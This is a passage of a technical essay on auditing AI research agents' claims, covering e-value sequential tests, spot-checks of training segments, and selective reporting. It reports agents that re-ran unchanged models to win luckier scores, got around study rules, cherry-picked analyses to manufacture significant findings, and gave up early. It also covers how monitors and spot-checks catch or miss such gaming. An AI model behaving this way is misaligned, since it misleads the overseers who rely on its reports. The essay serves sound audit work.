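An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The multipliers in Wald's test qualify. If the claim is sound, the average multiplier is

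0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1.

The running product of these multipliers is a test martingale, meaning it starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, never has an upward trend. It then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Ville's inequality says that the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. With α = 5%, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the hypothesis is true.

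The auditor can therefore check after every re-run, stop for any reason, and reject the claim if the product has reached 20. Two failures at the start are still enough, because they bring the product to 49. In this example, the chance of ever rejecting a sound claim is only about 2%, because the product usually jumps well past 20 when it crosses.

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that this is Wald's test without the lower limit. They also describe the practical advantage that one auditor can stop, with a product of 7 for example, and another can continue later by multiplying in new results. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that combining p-values from successive or dependent tests usually requires special corrections.

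### Betting on scores

A pass-or-fail rule ignores how far a re-run's rate was from the threshold. Rates of 28% and 45% are both failures, although 45% is much stronger evidence against the claim. Using the rates themselves can reduce the number of re-runs needed. If the auditor trusts that the rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, a fixed test to distinguish an average of 20% from one of 30% needs four re-runs instead of seven.

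Betting works without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose the hypothesis is that scores between 0 and 1 average at most m. Before each score x arrives, the auditor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/m and then multiplies the running product by

1 + λ(x − m).

If the true average is m or less, this factor has an expected value of at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The auditor can choose λ using all the earlier scores but not the next one.

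The method is efficient for checking a saved model. Suppose the agent claims that its trained model deceives on at most 20% of one kind of prompt, but the true rate is 30%. The auditor scores each answer as 1 if deceptive and 0 if honest, and sets λ to 0.625. A deceptive answer then multiplies the product by 1.5 and an honest one by 0.875. The product reaches 20 after about 110 answers on average, whereas a test with a fixed sample size and 5% error rates needs about 200.

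Checking the training method is harder because all the answers from one model share its seed, so each trained model supplies only one score. With the five re-runs described earlier, which averaged 24.8%, even the largest allowed stake raises the product only to 2.9. At that pace, reaching 20 would take about 15 re-runs. A t-test on the same five rates rejects an average of 20%, with a p-value of about 0.005. It needs fewer re-runs because it assumes the rates are roughly normal, whereas the bet must be valid for any distribution between 0% and 100%.

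An auditor who wants a range instead of a verdict can run such a test for every possible average and keep the values not yet rejected. These values form a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often the auditor looks at it. For each value, *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, splits the starting money between a bet that the average is higher and a bet that it is lower.

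Checking continuously makes the interval wider. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how models work internally, uses a simple method that divides the 5% error among all future checks. After 100 observations, its interval extends 26 points either way, compared with 14 for the corresponding interval at a fixed sample size. Betting methods usually give narrower intervals than this simple one.

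### When the alternative is wrong

The multipliers of 7 and 1/3 are the best choice only if unsound claims pass 30% of re-runs. Suppose a claim passes 70%, perhaps because the training works but less well than reported. The evidence against it tends to fall, and Wald's test accepts the claim about 69% of the time. This doesn't violate the error guarantee, which covers only the two pass rates the auditor specified.

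Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, calculate how much power a sequential test can lose when the effect size is unknown. In their example, with at most 100 observations, an ordinary fixed test detects a real effect 91% of the time. A sequential test given the exact effect size detects the effect 79% of the time, and one that has to estimate the size from the data detects it 47% of the time.

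They also show how to avoid the loss. After each observation, the auditor calculates how likely the planned fixed test is to end in rejection if the hypothesis being tested is true. These probabilities form a valid sequential test that agrees with the fixed test at the end. For the seven-run test, the probability reaches 1 after three failures and 0 after five passes, so stopping once the verdict is settled is an example of their method. The method saves fewer runs when scores are continuous. In their illustration, the probability of rejection exceeded 99.9% only after 77 of the 100 observations.

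A low e-value against a claim may mean only that the auditor bet on the wrong alternative, as with the 70% pass rate, so it isn't evidence for the claim. To accept a claim, the auditor needs a separate test of the hypothesis that it is unsound. In the simple example, this test uses the reciprocals of the same multipliers, so a pass multiplies the evidence for the claim by 3 and a failure divides it by 7. If the claim passes 30% of re-runs or fewer, the average multiplier is at most 1. Three passes give 27, which exceeds the threshold of 20.

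Those three passes rule out a pass rate of 30% but not one of 70%. To rule out every rate up to 70%, an auditor has to use smaller multipliers, about 1.29 for a pass and 1/3 for a failure. It then takes 12 passes in a row to reach 20, and confirming a sound claim takes about 26 re-runs on average. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a test of this form to decide whether one answer is common enough among a model's samples, by testing the hypothesis that the answer's probability is at most a chosen threshold.

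Sometimes neither test is likely to succeed within the budget, and the auditor should stop for futility. For example, an equivalence test against a single reported run can never pass with a 5-point margin, so the auditor shouldn't begin it. Stopping for futility doesn't increase the risk of a wrong rejection, but it leaves the claim unconfirmed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives tests of AI agents a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases, as the correspondence test does. Without this verdict, an agent could benefit from submitting claims too expensive to check.

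### Savings measured in 2026

Several groups have tested early stopping on language-model evaluations. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that process images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 20% of the benchmark. Most of that saving didn't require sequential testing, because the width of the interval around the score depends mainly on the number of examples, and an ordinary formula could have predicted that width.

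Their comparisons between pairs of models are a better test of early stopping. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the method typically used the whole benchmark without reaching a verdict. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, also concludes that savings depend on difficulty. An auditor should therefore expect to save the most on claims that are clearly right or clearly wrong.

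*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops a run when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine experiments, most with 200 test items and ten attempts at each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. These differences understate the real error, because the shortened run is part of the full run and the full run is also noisy.

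The test items must be in random order, because a run that begins with the easy ones could stop too soon. As a precaution, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width when the measured success rate falls below 1%. This matters for safety tests, where a single rare success may be the most important result. None of the nine experiments had a rate low enough to trigger the rule, but Pilditch tested it separately.

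*CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods to reach the same precision. It chooses which answers to grade partly from the model's outputs on the whole test set, so it reduces grading and human labeling but still requires generating answers for the whole set. An auditor would find it more useful for calibrating a grader than for reducing the number of training runs.

Selecting test questions by how informative they are expected to be may not help much either. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. Picking questions at random often worked about as well, and poor predictions slowed the test down. Their data were synthetic, so the result may not carry over to real benchmarks.

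Full runs of AI agents cost more than single answers, so stopping early saves more money. Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 tasks with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. He reports that Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%, but elsewhere in the paper he gives a typical saving of about 50%. The 78% figure comes from only three kinds of task, and the agents may have been easy to classify.

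### Which claim to re-run first

An auditor with many claims and a limited budget should first re-run those where the result is most likely to prevent a costly mistake. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, give the decision rule for a single claim. The auditor should reject it when the evidence against it is at least

(chance it is sound × cost of wrongly rejecting it) / (chance it is unsound × cost of wrongly accepting it).

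Both chances are the auditor's estimates before any re-run. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being sound, and wrongly accepting it would be five times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The threshold is then 0.8/(0.2 × 5) = 0.8. With no re-runs the evidence is 1, which is above the threshold, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the claim yet, even though it is probably sound. A single pass lowers the evidence to 1/3, which is below the threshold, so the auditor can accept the claim.

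To the auditor, one more re-run is worth the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after that re-run. The table shows this value for three invented claims, using the same losses as before and the pass rates of 90% and 30%. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| Claim | Chance it is unsound | Loss if wrongly accepted | Loss if wrongly rejected | Value of one re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
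| A | 20% | 100 | 20 | 8.4 |
| B | 50% | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| C | 1% | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Claim B is the most doubtful, but A is worth more to check because a mistake about it would do so much harm. If a re-run of A cost four times as much as one of B, the auditor should start with B. One re-run of C is worth nothing, because the auditor would accept C even if that re-run failed. Two failures would change the decision, so a pair of re-runs has some value, but only about 0.3.

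The weak point of this calculation is the prior doubt, which the auditor has to estimate. The agent's record on earlier claims is a reasonable starting point, and exact checks on stored labels, which take little compute, can raise or lower the estimate before anyone trains a model. The auditor can also revise the order of re-runs as results arrive. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which uses human audits to correct a model's scores of competing options, shows that confidence sequences stay valid when earlier results determine what to audit next.

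### False acceptances over many claims

The share of accepted claims that are unsound depends on how many unsound claims were submitted, as well as on the test's 5% error rate per claim. Suppose an agent submits 200 claims and the auditor runs Wald's test on each. If 40 are unsound, the auditor accepts one or two of them along with 157 sound ones, so about 1% of the accepted claims are unsound. If 180 are unsound, the auditor accepts about six of them along with 20 sound ones, so the share is 24%. An agent that generates many speculative claims can therefore get a large share of unsound ones onto a list of "confirmed" results, even though every test works as designed.

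The strictest remedy limits the chance of accepting even one unsound claim to 5%. The auditor divides this 5% among all future claims, for example by giving the nth claim a share of 5% × 6/(π²n²). These shares never total more than 5%, however many claims arrive. The first claim then needs evidence of 33, the tenth 3,290 and the hundredth about 329,000. Because each pass triples the evidence, the first claim needs only four passes in a row, the tenth eight and the hundredth twelve.

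For most purposes, it is enough to limit the expected share of accepted claims that are wrong. Suppose the auditor has K claims, each with an e-value that measures the evidence for it. The auditor accepts the k claims with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them are at least

K/(αk).

If the auditor accepts k claims, each unsound one adds 1/k to the share of accepted claims that are wrong. By the rule, 1/k is at most α/K times that claim's e-value. An unsound claim's e-value averages at most 1, so all K claims together can add at most α to the expected share. With 100 claims and α = 5%, accepting 50 requires an e-value of at least 40 for each, which takes four straight passes. Accepting only ten requires at least 200 for each, which takes five.

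This argument requires each claim's e-value to be valid. It works even when the claims aren't independent, which is useful because an agent's claims often share code and assumptions.

### Re-runs that share a shift

Multiplying the evidence from several re-runs is valid only if their errors are independent, or at least if the hypothesis still predicts each result correctly given the earlier ones. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) easily meets this condition because it tests game-playing agents on independent hands against fixed opponents. Re-runs on one cluster with one grader don't meet it, because any change in the software or grader affects all of them.

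Suppose the auditor's set-up raises every deception rate by four percentage points, as in the earlier example of a reference run. A method that truly averages 20% appears to average 24% and passes only 71% of re-runs. Wald's test then rejects the sound claim about 28% of the time instead of 2%. If the set-up lowers every rate by four points, the test accepts a useless method about 37% of the time instead of 3%. Stricter limits don't help, because every extra re-run has the same shift.

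The auditor should therefore measure the shift with a reference run before starting the test, and spread the re-runs over different set-ups where possible. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read stock-price charts, handles dependence by grouping related observations into blocks and betting once on each block. Similarly, an auditor who does four re-runs on each of three clusters could average the results within each cluster and treat the three averages as three observations.

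An auditor who can't tell whether two e-values are independent can still validly average them, as van Meer and Koning's rules for combining e-values imply. But two e-values of 7 average to 7, whereas their product would be 49. With averaging, a second re-run on the same cluster with the same grader can confirm the first failure without adding enough evidence to reject the claim.

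## Checking runs that cost too much to repeat

The tests in the last section need at least a few complete re-runs. An auditor can afford those for a two-hour fine-tuning run, but not for every large experiment. OPEN-1B needed four weeks on 48 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $65,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use in their reproduction benchmark. Five re-runs with new seeds would cost more than $320,000.

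An auditor can still check parts of a run that costs too much to repeat. Suppose the agent in the running example had fine-tuned a very large model for $40,000 and again reported that deceptive answers fell from 30% to 20%. The table lists five checks, with invented prices.

| Check | What the agent must have saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the stored answers again | Prompts, answers, the grader's prompt and replies | A few dollars |
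| Generate and grade new answers | Final weights, prompts, generation settings | Slightly more |
| Retrain 5 of 100 segments | Full checkpoints, data in order, code, software versions | $2,000 |
| Repeat the experiment on a model a tenth of the size | Code, data, a reported result at that size | $4,000 |
| Repeat the whole run | Code, data, seed, software versions | $40,000 |

### Stored answers and saved weights

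An auditor can find arithmetic mistakes, misread replies and some of the grader's errors by recounting the labels and grading the stored answers again. But these checks would not detect an agent that made up the answers or replaced the worst ones with better ones.

Checking stored files can still expose many false claims. In the benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, a language model audited each agent's logs and outputs, sometimes recomputing scores with its own scripts, but never re-ran an experiment. The agents claimed to have reproduced a paper's result in 128 runs, and the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. It confirmed 10 for an agent that had claimed 43, and 27 for another that had claimed 19. The auditor's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

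If the agent also saved the final weights, the auditor can generate new answers to the 400 prompts. If the rate is near 20%, the agent is unlikely to have invented the original answers or got them through lucky sampling. Testing the model on new prompts can show whether it is honest only on the original 400. These tests don't show how the agent produced the weights. It may have used undeclared training examples, or tried fifty seeds and kept the best model.

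*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic protocol for cases where a developer refuses to share a model's weights. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses an evaluation, and the developer then proves the result without revealing the weights.

### Retraining a segment

To check how the agent produced the weights, an auditor has to repeat some of the training. The agent's checkpoints divide the run into segments. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the same examples in the same order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

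In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check so that model owners could prove they had done the work of training a model. The owner saves the weights at intervals, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples. For each epoch (one pass through the data), a verifier then repeats the segments between saves where the weights moved furthest. Honest training usually moves the weights gradually, so a large jump is more suspicious. If each epoch has ten segments and the verifier checks one, it repeats a tenth of the run.

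It helps to check short segments of a training run because rounding differences accumulate over a long one. In one experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the distance between the original and repeated weights as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. This fraction was about 0.001 when they repeated single steps from saved weights, but 0.97 when they repeated the whole run, which made the copy almost as different as an unrelated model. PyTorch's deterministic settings only reduced the whole-run figure to 0.58. A tolerance wide enough to accept an honest repeat is therefore strict for a short segment but almost meaningless for a whole run.

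Researchers have since shown that forged training records can pass some checks of this kind. One defense is to remove the tolerance and require an exact match, which Srivastava and colleagues do using the rounding logs described earlier. They estimate that proof-of-learning would have to save the weights at every step to get a low error rate, which would take over 140 times as much storage as their method. Another defense is to restrict the choices a forger can make.

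### Checking the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take the second approach. They also test whether the trainer used the declared data, relying on the fact that a model remembers recent examples best. For any training example,

memorization = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on this example).

This number should jump between the checkpoint before the model sees the example and the one after, unless the trainer skipped the example. The auditor only has to run the model, and a 1% sample of the examples is enough. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it on the same text. The auditor then retrains only the segments that look suspicious.

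In experiments on GPT-2, the memorization test could distinguish honestly reported training segments from ones where the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the memorization test didn't detect it, but the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed the difference.

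Smaller additions can go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap for safety experiments, where a few hundred undeclared examples might be enough to change a model's answers to 400 prompts. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist before the run begins. The test assumes that models briefly overfit to recent data, but Srivastava and colleagues add that this may not always happen.

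Choi and colleagues make forgery harder by calculating the training seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a number chosen by the trainer. The seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, so a forger can't adjust the data afterwards without changing both. The trainer's number allows experiments with several seeds, so an agent could still try thousands of numbers and report the best result unless the auditor chooses the number.

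### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has n segments, m of them are wrong, and the auditor checks k at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong segment is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k checked segments are among the n − m correct ones. The table gives the chance of detection for a run with 100 segments.

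| Wrong segments | 5 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% | over 99% |
| 20 | 68% | 99% | over 99% |

An auditor would have to check 95 segments to have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong one in a run of 100, which is almost as much work as repeating the run. Long runs with widespread faults require checking a much smaller share. If a tenth of the segments are wrong, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 25 checks in a run of 100 segments (25% of the run) and 29 checks in a run of 10,000 (0.3%).

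Spot checks are good for catching faults that affect much of a run, such as a fabricated record, the wrong dataset or a misreported learning rate. If every segment is wrong, checking one is enough. Spot checks are poor at catching a small, deliberate change, which may be what a safety auditor fears most. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that one altered step can change all the later weights, even if the trainer computes every later step correctly. Only the segment with the altered step would fail the check.

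A hardware fault can have the same effect. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that a checksum can show that a stored checkpoint is the one the trainer saved, but not that its numbers were right.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about partial re-running, suggesting it can verify practically all properties of a training run, including its architecture, settings and data. That is reasonable for the segments an auditor repeats, but for the rest the auditor has only the probabilities in the table.

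### Keeping the draw fair

The formula assumes the agent can't change the record after learning which segments the auditor will check. Xia and colleagues have the trainer seal all the records before the draw, and *OVIG* (2026) draws its sample only after the trainer has committed to the final model and checkpoints.

In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer posts a hash of the checkpoints to a public ledger after each epoch. The trainer keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, if the number of draws is fixed and the trainer learns each one during the run, the trainer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run.

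According to Xia and colleagues, each checkpoint used for a segment check must contain the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule. With the common Adam optimizer, the averages take twice as much space as the weights. A checkpoint for an adapter with 20 million weights would take about 240 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so 100 checkpoints would fit on a laptop. For full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 checkpoints would take almost 10 terabytes.

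*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to save storage by keeping fewer checkpoints and recomputing the missing ones. The auditor then repeats more training for each check. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, checking one randomly chosen step means repeating 10.5 steps on average.

Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor can do better than picking training steps purely at random. They ranked steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight changes were, and sampled more heavily from the top. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps where the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with false learning rates, but increased it by 38% in one with skipped updates.

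The researchers also chose how many steps to sample by using their knowledge of which were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A uniform random draw is therefore the safer default, and the auditor can add a few suspicious segments. Running a test that takes little compute on every segment is better than sampling when faults are confined to one or two segments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this for records that present parts of different runs as a single run, where only the join may be false.

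Spot checks don't always keep an audit's total computation low. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on models with at most 500,000 parameters, each submission's spot check took under 1.5 seconds. But their method also requires the verifier to train a reference model, which brought the total computation to 1.5 to 2.3 times that of one training run. For a single result, that is more than repeating the experiment would take. The spot check accounted for most of the method's accuracy, so an auditor with deterministic software could probably skip the reference run.

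### Repeating a smaller experiment

An auditor can also save money by repeating a smaller version of the experiment. Papers usually emphasize their largest model, but many also report a smaller one that supports the same claim. For each of the 100 papers in their benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest reported configuration that still established the central claim. They capped the estimated compute at 96 H100-hours, or $192. The average allowance was about 26 hours, or $51, and the average attempt cost $12.21, including model fees. Only 20 of the 100 compute estimates came from the papers themselves, so research agents could help auditors by reporting the cost of every configuration.

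In the example, the auditor could train ten small models with different seeds for the price of one large run. If deception falls in all ten, the method works at that size and the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed. Checking segments of the original run can't provide this evidence.

A small re-run leaves the large-scale result untested. One of the weak-to-strong agents' methods did well on small models but brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. A small re-run could have confirmed the first result without revealing the second. Conversely, Schreiber and Goldstein found clear emergent misalignment in the largest model they tested but none in several smaller ones. A failed small re-run is therefore weak evidence against a claim about a large model, unless the agent also reported success at the small size.

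Agents can make small re-runs more informative by reporting results at several experiment sizes. If the auditor confirms a steady effect at three sizes it can afford to re-run, the effect becomes more plausible at a fourth that is too expensive to repeat. But an agent that expects auditors to repeat only the cheap experiments could report those honestly and exaggerate the result of the expensive one, so the auditor should also spot-check the large run.

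A small re-run can also reveal problems before anyone pays for a large one. Before pretraining any models with a billion parameters, Chang and colleagues rebuilt a published training run of a 150-million-parameter model. They had registered a rule to stop and investigate if the re-run's evaluation results differed from the original's by more than 1%. The largest difference was 4.7%, and the difference at the end of training was 2.0%. The 1% tolerance may have been too strict, because it was based on two evaluations of the same checkpoint, which left out variation between training runs. They also registered a looser test, predicting that a run with a new seed would fall within two standard deviations of the published runs' average.

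### Repeating the whole run

Only a full re-run with a new seed, which would cost $40,000, directly tests whether the large-scale result was lucky. For $20,000, the auditor could instead restart from a checkpoint halfway through the run and shuffle the remaining data differently. A large change in the deception rate would suggest that chance played a part in the original result. A small change would be less informative, because both runs share the same first half.

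A full re-run would cost $40,000 here and might still be inconclusive. As calculated earlier, if single runs have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, a re-run at 30% can't refute one reported run at 20%. Training the small models first would help the auditor decide whether to pay for the large one. If the small models' rates had a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the large model was about as stable, the two large runs should differ by no more than about 5.5 points. A re-run at 30% would then be strong evidence against the report.

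## Selective reporting by research agents

Every comparison so far between a report and a re-run has depended on the reported run being typical. It isn't typical if the agent trained twenty models and reported only the one with the fewest deceptive answers. The report could be accurate in every detail, and a re-run with the same seed would reproduce it exactly, even if the training has no effect on deception.

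### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose the training has no effect, so new models average 30% deceptive answers, with the single-run standard deviation of 5.4 points used earlier. The agent trains several models and reports the lowest rate. The table shows the average rate it would report if the rates are normally distributed.

| Models trained | Luck of the best one, in standard deviations | Average reported rate |
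|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23.7% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21.7% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 19.9% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 17.9% |
| 150 | 2.6 | 15.7% |

An agent that tries 20 seeds and reports only the best result would typically report about 20%, the figure in the running example, even if the training does nothing. Among 150 equally good methods, the best scores about 2.6 standard deviations better than their shared true level by chance.

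In a real search the methods differ in quality, so the winner is usually partly good and partly lucky. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in one score and τ is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality, the best of 150 scores overstates the winner's quality by about

2.6 · s² / √(s² + τ²).

If the methods differ as much as the noise does (τ = s), the overstatement is 1.9s. If they differ three times as much, it is 0.8s. The overstatement therefore grows as the methods become more alike, and it is largest when the agent is choosing only among seeds.

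Selection also makes charts of progress misleading. A line showing the best score so far never falls, and it would rise even if all 150 methods were equally good.

Re-runs with new seeds would show that the training is useless, but not whether the agent selected which result to report. A single model trained this way has about a 3% chance of scoring 20% or lower, but there is a 48% chance that at least one of 20 such models will. To tell bad luck from selection, the auditor has to know how many models the agent trained.

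### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues looked for selective reporting in their study that set agents to train well-known faults out of models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and send the weights to a separate program for scoring. A shared leaderboard ranked the results. Some benchmarks used model graders, so the same weights could score higher on a second attempt.

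An AI monitor read the full record of each of 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-run an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other 13, agents got around the study's rules in different ways.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues say that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

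A larger bias in the study comes from selecting the best score, which can mislead even without cheating. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method for each fault with the best idea from experienced human researchers. The agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. The researchers contributed 30 ideas across seven faults, about four per fault. Among four equally good ideas, luck would raise the top score by only about 1.0 standard deviation. The researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

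The study has three safeguards against selection. Before training, the agent must write a short paper that describes the method, the reasons for it, the data and the settings, without any results. The system freezes this text and later publishes it unchanged alongside the score. A second monitor rejects the paper if the code differs materially from its description, and the scoring program rejects any method whose code has changed since approval. These safeguards prevent an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the result. However, the agent can still write 150 such papers and draw attention to the luckiest, so freezing the papers doesn't reduce the bias in the best score.

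Testing on a benchmark the agents never see reduces the bias from selective reporting. The operating system blocks their access to its data. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. If the methods did nothing and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand, so the agents' methods almost certainly have some effect. The held-out scores also give a fairer estimate of the size of that effect, because the leaderboard ranking didn't use them.

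For further tests, however, Chen and colleagues picked whichever leading method had the highest held-out score. This reintroduces some selection effect, so they treat the held-out benchmark as part of the selection process and use a final audit as the test. The audit tool, Petri, puts a model through simulated scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. Nobody used its scores to choose a method, so luck in the earlier scores couldn't carry over. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

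The protection disappears once an agent optimises for the audit score. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time to improve that model's Petri score. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is again the highest of many noisy scores, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider than seven points.

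### Agents that dropped their own claims

Agents sometimes drop impressive claims and report negative results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both submissions. But the logs contained no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when tests went badly. One agent ran a comparison that overturned its own headline claim. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick.

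This is encouraging, but the whole study consists of five runs, including two pilots. The negative results were also weak, because the agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no such method could work. Some collaborators considered giving up this early similar to gaming the task, though Kirgis and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes it.

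Incentives may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's study. Chen and colleagues' agents were competing for a high score, while these agents had to satisfy critical reviewers. A heavily qualified negative result is easy to defend to such reviewers. In safety research, "we found no sign of deception" is a negative result, and often the one a developer hopes for. An agent that gives up after one small test would regularly produce such findings without hiding anything.

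People can also report results selectively after the agents have finished. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Choosing among analyses

An agent doesn't need a second training run to select a result. It can choose among ways of analysing the data it already has.

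Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded. The first agent reported a fall of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for each extra 10 units of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060.

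Fa and Culjak present these results as conflicting, but the second interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found a less precise analysis, which couldn't rule out the effect, and reported this as no evidence of an effect. An auditor who compared only the agents' conclusions would miss that. Fa and Culjak propose requiring an agent to try to refute its own claim and publish the attempts. This is sensible, but an agent can choose weak tests as easily as it chooses a favourable analysis.

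Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often selection produces false findings. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each recorded twice. They prompted agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact regression. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna.

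With 18 independent outcomes, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets. To reach 98%, GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched over more than outcomes, for example over subgroups or control variables.

Each analysis was fine by itself, and the error came from choosing it after seeing the data, so neither reading the code nor running it again would reveal the problem. In a companion experiment, programs written by GPT-6-Luna gave significant results on only 4% to 6% of new datasets with no effect, as a valid test should. In another application, AI reviewers judged at least 98.5% of the agent's analyses methodologically sound.

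Agents' behaviour also changes between models and tasks. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the Stanford experiment described earlier, in which agents with different personas reached opposing conclusions about immigration. The effect recurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna also produced the 98% false-positive rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to pick the most compelling result from a well-known study of minimum wages, but it found significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials that had none. An auditor therefore can't infer from an agent's good behaviour on one task that it won't select results on another.

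### Correcting the p-value by replaying the agent

An AI agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so it is possible to find out what it would have reported if the data had come out differently, which nobody can do with human researchers. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to estimate how much a result depends on selection and to correct the p-value for it.

In one example, GPT-6-Luna was asked for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare, based on survey data from 46 countries. The agent tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to want the government to support the unemployed (p = 0.0123).

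1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, here 16 of the 46 countries at a time.
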